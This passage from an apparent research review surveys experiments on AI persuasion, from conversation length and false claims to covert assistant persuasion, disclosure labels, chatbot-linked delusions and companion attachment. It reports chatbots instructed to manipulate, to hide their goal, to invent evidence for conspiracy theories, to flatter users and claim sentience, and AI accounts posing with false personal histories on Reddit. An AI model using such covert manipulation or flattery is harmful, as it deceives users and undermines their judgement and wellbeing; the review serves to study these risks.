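Four studies by Sandra Matz and colleagues, summarised by Dalmiere and colleagues, provide better evidence for personalisation. Among 1,788 people, messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the recipient were more influential than untailored messages. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the results of such studies differ partly because researchers define personalisation differently. A message written for an extrovert could help sell something that people have no strong views about, but do little in an argument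 over taxes, where the same facts are relevant to everyone.

A chatbot could also respond to people's bodily signals. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In half of the conversations, the headset sent the model their heart rate and pupil size, at first without their knowledge. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with the signals and 26% of those without. On a seven-point scale, the shift was 0.57 points larger with the signals, but the confidence interval is wide (0.06 to 1.07).

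This experiment comes as close as any of these to showing a hidden technique, but it fails the second of the six checks. When the researchers withheld the signals, they also removed the instructions to work out the person's state of mind and choose a suitable tone. Those instructions could have produced the whole effect, perhaps by making the chatbot more assertive, since it asked fewer questions when it had them. Giving the model the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate would show whether the signals themselves mattered. The result is a good reason to run that test with a few hundred people, but until someone does, it is little reason to change a forecast.

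### Manipulative tactics and reading minds

If AI's advantage came from manipulation, a model that used more manipulative tactics should persuade more people. When Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, using more of these tactics did not persuade more people. The model moved people more than information cards did, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate them.

Their results for particular tactics are mixed. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tactics they tested. A model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

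The finance and health tests are a reason not to dismiss manipulation altogether. The model strengthened more people's existing investment preferences when it was instructed to manipulate than when it wasn't. On health, only the model instructed to manipulate changed more people's minds than the cards did. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether the tactics themselves made the difference. A forecaster should allow for some extra effect from manipulation in such cases, but these experiments don't show how large it would be.

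Another possibility is that models persuade by working out what someone is thinking. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which the persuader has to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. A listener who hears nothing new will stick with a second proposal, and a listener who hears everything will switch to the third. The persuader wins only by revealing the right facts and withholding others, which requires first finding out what the listener knows and wants.

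The first listener was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, succeeded in 6% of games against it, no better than if it had revealed facts at random. Human persuaders succeeded in 29%. When the researchers showed the persuaders what the program knew and wanted, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%, which shows that o3 could use this information but was bad at getting it.

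This hardly mattered with real people who chose according to their own views. Without being shown anything about the listener, o3 succeeded in 43% of games and human persuaders in 37%, which is not a significant difference. The model asked about half as many questions as the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. Here too, it seems to have persuaded people by giving them more information.

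When o3 could see the listener's answers to a short survey, it succeeded in 94% of games, compared with 54% for human persuaders. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the benefit to o3 of seeing the answers was not significant when the researchers included games they had originally excluded. The result would be worrying if it held up. Knowing exactly which facts someone lacks may be much more useful than knowing their age and party, and a newer model might be better at asking people what they know. The experiment shows that a model can be persuasive without this skill, so a model that acquired it might become more persuasive.

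### Whether people argue back less

Some of AI's advantage might come from listeners being less guarded. People tend to look for objections when they notice someone trying to persuade them, and they may do this less with a chatbot. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu, found that people were more receptive to messages they disagreed with when told that an AI had written them. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

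If people lower their guard because they don't think the chatbot wants anything, telling them that it does should make them more guarded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade does reduce its effect. This weakness is ordinary, since people also lower their guard with a doctor or a friend who seems to have nothing to gain.

In the GPT-4 debates, people were more likely to agree with an opponent they thought was an AI. But FBK Magazine, published by an Italian research institute, points out that agreeing could have caused the belief, because someone who has just lost an argument may prefer to think they lost to a machine.

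Lower resistance to the AI label can't explain most of the lead over the debaters, because the slowed AI lost that lead while seeming only 7.5 points out of 100 more human. Speed and length may also reduce resistance by making it harder to think of objections. Nearly 300 words arriving at once are hard to answer point by point, and someone still reading the fourth claim has had little time to doubt the first. Slowing the AI gave people a minute and a half between messages to think of objections, and fewer claims to object to. The experiment is therefore about as consistent with this explanation as with the idea that each claim adds to the case.

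Hackenburg and colleagues note that views people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner, but when they re-surveyed participants later, they found no sign that AI's effects faded faster than those of human persuaders. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people. An experiment could test that idea by showing everyone the same long message, giving half of them time to write down objections, and comparing how much the two groups changed their views.

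### True and false claims

Persuasion by ordinary means can do as much harm as persuasion by secret means if the claims are false, and people are poor at noticing false claims. In the contests with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders won 81% of disagreements when they were arguing for the truth and 71% when they were not, a much smaller drop than for human persuaders, who won 59% and 34%.

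In the study of 19 models, what made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Picking the most persuasive replies lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. With every method combined, about 30% of claims would be inaccurate.

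The false claims look more like a side effect than the source of the AI's persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in ten minutes may run out of accurate ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. They compared chatbots that argued for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. A check of the theories in the first three experiments rated about nine in ten false. Except where noted in the table, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence.

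| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False share of its claims for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
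| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |

On average, the models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version argued for a theory just as readily. A higher share of false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive either, since among the three newer models, Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims.

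The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. When people in the last experiment wrote a mock social media post, debunking changed what they were willing to share much more than promotion did. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But that correction came immediately, and someone misled by a chatbot at home would have no researcher there to correct the false claims.

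Developers can make a model less effective at promoting false theories. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o, having to look for accurate evidence, ended up arguing against the theory it was told to promote. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory, it mostly argued against it even without the accuracy instruction, and lowered belief by 14 points.

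However, accurate claims can also mislead people. Even under the instruction, conversations that promoted a theory raised belief in it a little. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about five points. A fact-checker might find no errors in such a conversation, because a chatbot can mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s, add a few real coincidences, leave out the ordinary explanation for each, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion.

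## Correcting laboratory results for time, reach and attention

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people agree to talk to a chatbot, discuss a subject the researchers chose, and give their opinion again a few minutes later. Outside the laboratory, months may pass before the opinion matters, the subject may never come up, and most people may ignore the chatbot or suspect its motives. Each of these differences usually reduces the effect, and researchers have measured roughly how much.

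### How much of the effect lasts

The longest follow-up comes from the contests between AI and skilled human persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same policy questions again, and 2,782 people answered. The AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (confidence interval −1.1 to 1.9), so it may have disappeared. The AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 points.

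The effect on donations also faded. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1 and asked how much they wanted to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 points on the day of the experiment to 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

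Studies with shorter follow-ups have found that more of the effect remains. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing for more generous policies towards illegal immigrants. More than half of each effect remained after five weeks. In the study of 19 models, about two fifths of the effect remained after a month. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that their participants' belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months, with no sign of recovering.

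The table converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Persuader and subject | Delay | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on policies towards immigrants (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 9.1 points | 5.2 points | 57% |
| Video on the same policies (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 8.7 points | 4.9 points | 56% |
| AI on British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Median of 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
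| People on British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Median of 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The longer delay explains part of the difference, but the effect does not seem to fade at a constant rate. If the AI's effect had kept losing 43% every five weeks, less than 1% of it would have been left after ten months. This comparison is rough because it spans different experiments, but it suggests that people lose most of the effect early and keep a small part of it for much longer. A forecaster who calculates a half-life from a one-month follow-up will probably underestimate what remains after a year.

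The subject probably matters too. A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, and someone who learns of good evidence against it may still find it less plausible months later. Opinions on policy also depend on parties, friends and the news, which keep influencing people after the chatbot stops. The subject can't be the whole explanation, because the voters in Miami kept their warmer feelings towards transgender people for three months after a ten-minute talk. An experiment could separate the effect of the subject from that of the delay by following the same people at several intervals on both kinds of subject.

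Some of the 11 points that the AI's effect lost may never have been persuasion. If people first exaggerated their agreement to please the researchers, they had less reason to do so ten months later, and the follow-up can't distinguish this from forgetting. The remaining effect is harder to dismiss because, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, politeness or inattention doesn't easily explain an effect that lasts for months.

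In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people discussed moral questions with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgements. An index of how far they moved in its direction rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. But the index also rose after a neutral conversation, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two conversations rose only from 0.107 to 0.128. With so few people, that increase is no evidence that the chatbot's effect grew over time.

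For opinions on policy, the ten-month result implies reducing the immediate effect to about 15% of its initial size, though the confidence interval runs from 3% to 26%. This reduction doesn't apply if people act the same day, such as by signing a petition or sending money. A persuader who can choose the timing can also wait until just before a vote, or come back several times. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should answer whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect.

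### When the subject has to come up by itself

Repeated influence might also come from an assistant that people already use every day for other things. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the topic arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

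Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation worked about as well on these participants as chatbots had in earlier survey experiments, such as the one on college fees for immigrants. The small result therefore can't be explained by unusually stubborn participants or by a policy on which nobody could have moved them. The difference must come from how the two chatbots presented their arguments, how much argument people got, or when they got it.

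The estimate for secret persuasion is small and imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect could then be anything from zero to about 0.12, which is a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that range.

The average also doesn't show how persuasive the hidden arguments were to the users who encountered them. Suppose only one user in ten brought up the policy. An effect of 0.34 standard deviations on those users, and none on the others, would produce the same average of 0.034. Alternatively, every user might have discussed the policy and barely changed their views. The first possibility would be more worrying for subjects that people often raise with a chatbot, such as health or money. The open conversation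 also came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of an argument from the first week.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That conclusion is fair for an assistant that tries to persuade users only when the subject comes up. An assistant could instead steer conversations towards the subject, although users might notice and leave.

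Kalla's figure is an average that already includes people who never raised the policy, so a forecaster should not reduce it again to account for them. If the figure were exactly right, the company behind a popular assistant could move opinion on one policy by about a percentage point among all its users, enough to decide a close referendum.

### Getting people to start talking

A campaign without its own popular AI assistant first has to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. Most experiments measure only the second step, because they pay people to complete the first.

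In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found no sign that chatbots using Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were more persuasive than videos of people. They then estimated that, counting both exposure and persuasion, it would cost $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. Since the two were about equally persuasive, the saving presumably comes from cheaper exposure.

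In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video raised support for lower college fees by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, a campaign needs nearly eight conversations to gain one supporter, so a cost of $48 to $74 per supporter is roughly $6 to $10 per conversation. A more persuasive model that gained 20 supporters from every 100 conversations instead of 13 would cut the cost per supporter by about a third, provided people were just as willing to talk to it.

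A low cost per voter is of limited use if the campaign soon runs out of people who will talk. Chen and colleagues judged that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand than conversations with chatbots. The few figures on take-up, the share of people offered a conversation who actually have it, support that judgment. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 that summarises a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Without details of how they were asked, this figure is only a rough guide.

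The campaign in the 2026 midterm elections did a little better, getting replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Tadepalli adds that 10% to 20% of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would get about 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 conversations of an hour or more. Door-to-door fundraisers reach a far larger share of the people they try (36% of households opened the door in the North Carolina appeal), but each attempt takes a person's time.

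The people who reply are also unlikely to be typical. Some will be supporters who enjoy talking about politics. Their opinions have little room to move, but they might agree to vote or volunteer. Others will be opponents who want an argument. The average effect in a paid panel could be too high or too low for such a group, so multiplying it by the take-up rate gives only a first approximation.

Small differences in persuasive skill matter less than time, reach and attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital messages vary far more in reach than in persuasiveness. Doubling a campaign's take-up from 1% to 2% would gain more than replacing a champion debater with an AI, because the AI's effect was about one and a half times the debaters'.

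### What people know about the chatbot

Since August 2026, a European law has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Such disclosure seems to make little difference to persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a prominent label on 1,500 British adults, each of whom discussed a policy with a chatbot. A third saw no label, a third saw one saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw that label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Chen and colleagues instead had some of their chatbots claim to be human.

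Researchers have also tested more general warnings. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences saying that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. In the experiment on misconceptions about economics, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT, and some first read that it might be politically biased. In the conspiracy experiments of *Just the Facts*, the researchers told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them.

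| What people learned | Subject | Change in the chatbot's effect |
|---|---|---|
| It was an AI (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) | British policies | None detectable: 13.1 points with the label, 12.6 without |
| It was an AI, instead of a false claim that it was human (Chen and colleagues) | Policies towards immigrants | None detectable, at once or after five weeks |
| It might be politically biased (strongest version of the warning) | Economics | 28% smaller |
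| Chatbots can be told to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | American politics | 48% smaller |
| This chatbot's instructions, position and hidden goal (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) | British policies | About half as large: 6.3 points |
| The AI would try to persuade them (*Just the Facts*) | Conspiracy theories | None detectable |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. Even without it, at least 98% of participants knew they had talked to a chatbot, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label thought they remembered one. Participants who learned the chatbot's goal did get new information, and they reported arguing back more, found the chatbot more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

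A warning may not need to state the chatbot's exact aim. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told some participants which side the chatbot would take, but this worked no better than the general warning. The general warning didn't noticeably reduce trust in AI as a whole.

These percentages need some caution. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced the change in people's views by only 2.1 points on average, because there was little change to begin with. A warning from the researchers can also act as a demand characteristic, leading people to report less change than they feel.

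The conspiracy result is the main exception. When the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the warning appeared to reduce the effect by less than half. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes. Evidence that a supposed plot never happened is just as strong when it comes from someone with a motive. But in a policy dispute, where both sides have respectable arguments, knowing that a chatbot has left out one side's arguments is a good reason to discount what it says.

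A forecaster therefore has to consider whether the audience will know the campaign's purpose. A campaign that hides its purpose may get the full effect, while one whose purpose is obvious may get about half on political questions. The experiments can't show how many people would refuse to talk once they knew the purpose. In the British experiment, everyone had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before continuing, whereas a voter who gets a campaign's text can delete it.

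### Looking for persuasion outside experiments

The best-known covert test took place on a Reddit forum called Change My View, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. Their draft reported that these earned deltas several times as often as human comments usually did. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry over its ethics the researchers said they would not publish the results.

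The forum's users did not know they were in an experiment, so they felt no pressure to please a researcher. But the experiment did not randomly assign posts to receive AI or human comments, so the comparison with the usual rate could be misleading. Some of the AI accounts also used invented personal histories, including that of a rape survivor, so their success may have owed as much to false testimony as to argument. Everyone on the forum had asked for counterarguments, so the experiment did not test how to get the attention of people who have not.

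Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, its effects would be visible by now, and they are not. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

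His explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants have volunteered their attention and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes the milder point that it may be harder to turn the ability to persuade into real influence. The figures on take-up and the eight-week experiment support both claims.

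The election results are weaker evidence than they look, though. Advertisements made with AI are still advertisements, so their results can't show what a conversation would do. The advertisements tested in 2016 moved voting intentions by less than a percentage point. Also, not every campaign with a chatbot was trying to change minds. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI texting to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

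Even strong persuasion by text would have been almost impossible to detect. A 10-point shift among the 1.7% who replied would move the average among targeted voters by only 0.17 points, and winning over everyone who replied would raise the candidate's support by at most 1.7 points. Both figures are well below the four-point error in the polls. We can therefore infer from the election that AI texting reached too few people to matter much, but not how persuasive it was to the people it reached.

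The influence operations are a biased sample too, because OpenAI could report only those it caught. An operation that attracted a real audience might be easier to notice, or its operators might be better at hiding it. Still, the reported operations show that access to a capable model doesn't by itself bring an audience.

Campaigns could settle the question about texting by choosing at random which voters to contact. Detecting a change of 0.17 percentage points in the vote would take roughly 1.4 million voters in each group, assuming the researchers knew how each one voted. Turnout data would be easier to get, since American states record who voted but not how. If the chatbot asked its candidate's supporters to vote, a campaign could estimate its effect on the people who talked to it by dividing the difference in turnout between the two groups by the share of contacted voters who replied.

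## Allowing for the cases that averages miss

The corrections for time and reach apply to average effects. A forecaster may be more worried about one engineer who controls a dangerous system, or about the few users of a popular chatbot who lose touch with reality, but can learn almost nothing about either from averages.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on 999 people in every 1,000 and moves the remaining person by 80 points. The average shift is 0.08 points. In an experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the effect would be too small to detect. There is also a 37% chance that nobody in the chatbot group is susceptible. If one person is, the researchers will see one very large shift and may dismiss it as a misclick.

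When a study finds no cases, dividing 3 by the number of participants gives roughly the highest plausible rate. If a chatbot badly affects none of 3,000 participants, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or 800,000 people for a service with 800 million users.

Even that calculation assumes that the participants resemble the users. People in the middle of a manic episode seldom join a survey panel and finish the questionnaire, ethics committees expect researchers to protect vulnerable volunteers, and most experimental conversations last minutes, not weeks. Evidence about extreme cases therefore comes mostly from medical records, chat logs and news reports. At best, this evidence gives a rate, which is the number of cases divided by the number of people at risk. If the count misses cases, the rate is a lower bound. Often the evidence shows only that something can happen, not how often.

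### Delusions that grew during weeks of chatbot use

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps whatever the evidence. Since 2025, news organisations have reported many cases, often called "AI psychosis", of people who developed delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes a study of 17 such cases by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues. The people typically believed that they had discovered the true nature of reality, that the chatbot was sentient or divine, or that they and the chatbot were in love. They showed no sign of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that usually accompany illnesses such as schizophrenia.

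For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group, and had a language model label 391,562 messages. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This may be because romance keeps people talking, or because it is more likely to come up when people talk for hours.

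The logs show only that such cases exist. Moore and colleagues included only logs that showed delusions, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. The same chatbots may have flattered everybody just as much without harming most of them.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Technological folie à deux*, a review of the subject, that the delusions come from a feedback loop. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people like to hear that they are right, so chatbots learn to agree. A user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot takes it seriously. The user grows more certain and says so, and the chatbot, which bases each reply on the conversation so far, agrees with the stronger version. The researchers expect the danger to be greatest for people who draw firm conclusions from little evidence, as people with psychosis tend to, and for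 those with few friends to check their ideas against.

To test the idea, the researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played users with varying degrees of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But because both sides were language models, the simulation is better evidence that a paranoid user will make a chatbot more paranoid than that a chatbot will do the same to a real user.

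### Cause, amplification and coincidence

A chatbot may cause a delusion or amplify one that has already begun. Chatbot use and a delusion may also coincide by chance, because some of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots would have developed delusions anyway.

The order of events can sometimes rule out a cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He started spending most evenings alone with an AI only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment. The chatbot can't have caused an illness that came first, though it may have made recovery harder. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), drugs offered another explanation for the patient's mania,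 but the chatbot appeared to amplify his delusions by confirming them, and it contradicted medical advice.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked for such cases among 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 (0.013%) whose psychotic symptoms had apparently worsened with chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients, become the subject of the delusion in six, and triggered new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. The remaining patient fitted none of these categories.

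Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, but this doesn't mean the chatbot caused it. Symptoms often begin well before anyone treats them, and doctors may ask new patients more questions about recent habits. Most of the cases also date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became notorious for flattery. Chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing over the same period, so the timing doesn't show that GPT-4o was to blame.

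A Danish team made a similar search of nearly 54,000 patients' records and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Eleven of the 38, or about 0.02% of all the patients, had delusions. Both studies give a lower bound on how many patients had symptoms that a doctor might link to a chatbot, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots and the researchers could count only what someone had written down. The studies don't give a lower bound on the harm chatbots caused, since some of these patients might have become just as ill without one. They also don't give a rate for chatbot users, because the records don't show how many patients used chatbots.

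The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts this to about 560,000 people a week. The figure measures the rate of warning signs in messages, not of illness. OpenAI cautions that its detection system produces false alarms, which matter a great deal when the condition is rare. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms.

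Coincidence could account for the rest. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical, more than 2.5 million of them would have it even without using a chatbot. The 0.07% is therefore no evidence that chatbots make people ill, but chatbots could still have made tens of thousands of people worse. A company could test this by giving a randomly chosen group of users a less agreeable version of its chatbot and comparing how often signs of delusion appeared or worsened in that group and among users of the standard version.

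Even if chatbots cause delusions, that is different from superpersuasion. On the feedback account, the chatbot builds on whatever the user brings, and nobody chooses which belief develops or who comes to hold it. Someone who wanted to exploit this would do better to talk to millions of people and pursue the few who responded than to pick a target in advance. A success rate of one in 10,000 would give them plenty of victims but little chance of converting a particular official.

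### Companions and dependence

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, have far more time to influence someone than a chatbot in a ten-minute experiment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people become attached to a chatbot that seeks a relationship. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, and randomly assigned people to them.

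In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People with a warm version were also sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and this sign of attachment grew over the month. Much of the growth came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly be ordinary regret at an ending. Four weeks of conversation brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm versions.

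*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial with less worrying results. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. But commercial companions may do more to keep their users. The same paper cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt when people tried to say goodbye. These tactics kept people engaged for longer.

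Evidence about longer use is weaker because nobody has randomly assigned people to it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026). People who had kept up heavy social use reported slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have displaced human company, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots. The researchers measured later chatbot use and human contact in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

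The trials give good estimates of average attachment, but they could easily miss a severe dependence that affects one user in 1,000. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though this again measures signs rather than harm. To forecast persuasion, we still need to know how much more readily an attached user does what the chatbot asks. Researchers could measure this by repeating the four-week trial and having the warm and cold versions make the same request on the last day.

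### An adviser that is always wrong

Long contact could also protect people, if they learned from experience that a chatbot was unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this in four experiments. In one experiment, students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued with every student against an answer they had got right. Students were, on average, 95% sure of that answer. Half the students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

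| What students learned after each conversation | Switched to the wrong answer after four correct arguments | Switched to the wrong answer after four false arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

With about 50 students in each group, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The main result is that four false arguments in a row did not noticeably reduce trust unless the students were told the answers. The students were somewhat able to tell right advice from wrong. In the first four conversations, when they disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But their doubts about one answer did not carry over to the next question.

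People also did not work out why an adviser was wrong. In an earlier experiment, students who had learned the correct answers knew that their adviser was often wrong, but thought honest error was about as likely as deception.

These rates are accurate only for students answering puzzles in a few short conversations with nothing at stake. In the eight-week field experiment, an assistant's hidden arguments barely changed political views, which is a reason not to extend the rates to everything a chatbot might say. The rates apply best when people ask for advice they can't check. For example, someone who follows bad advice about a sister's motives may never discover the mistake, though they would notice a bad recipe when they ate the meal.

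### The dispute over brainwashing

In the 1950s, people drew sweeping conclusions from another set of extreme cases. After the Korean War, 21 American prisoners refused to go home, and many people blamed brainwashing, a supposed technique for replacing someone's beliefs against their will. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform" in China. His interviews are good evidence that people will make false confessions under thought reform. But much of what the Westerners did was a response to coercion, because their captors could punish them and deprive them of sleep. Few of them kept their captors' views for long once they were free.

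Some psychologists later applied the idea to new religious movements, most of which did not imprison anyone. The American Psychological Association asked a task force under Margaret Singer to report on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In 1987 the board that received the report rejected it, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, so it did not conclude that such methods were harmless.

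Former members' stories could not show how often recruitment failed. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who in 1979 attended residential courses run by the Unification Church, popularly known as the Moonies. About 90% had no further involvement, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. That rate is far too low for a technique that could overpower anyone's judgement. But these people had chosen to attend, and an organisation that could keep even 3% of those it invited for a weekend would easily grow if it could invite millions.

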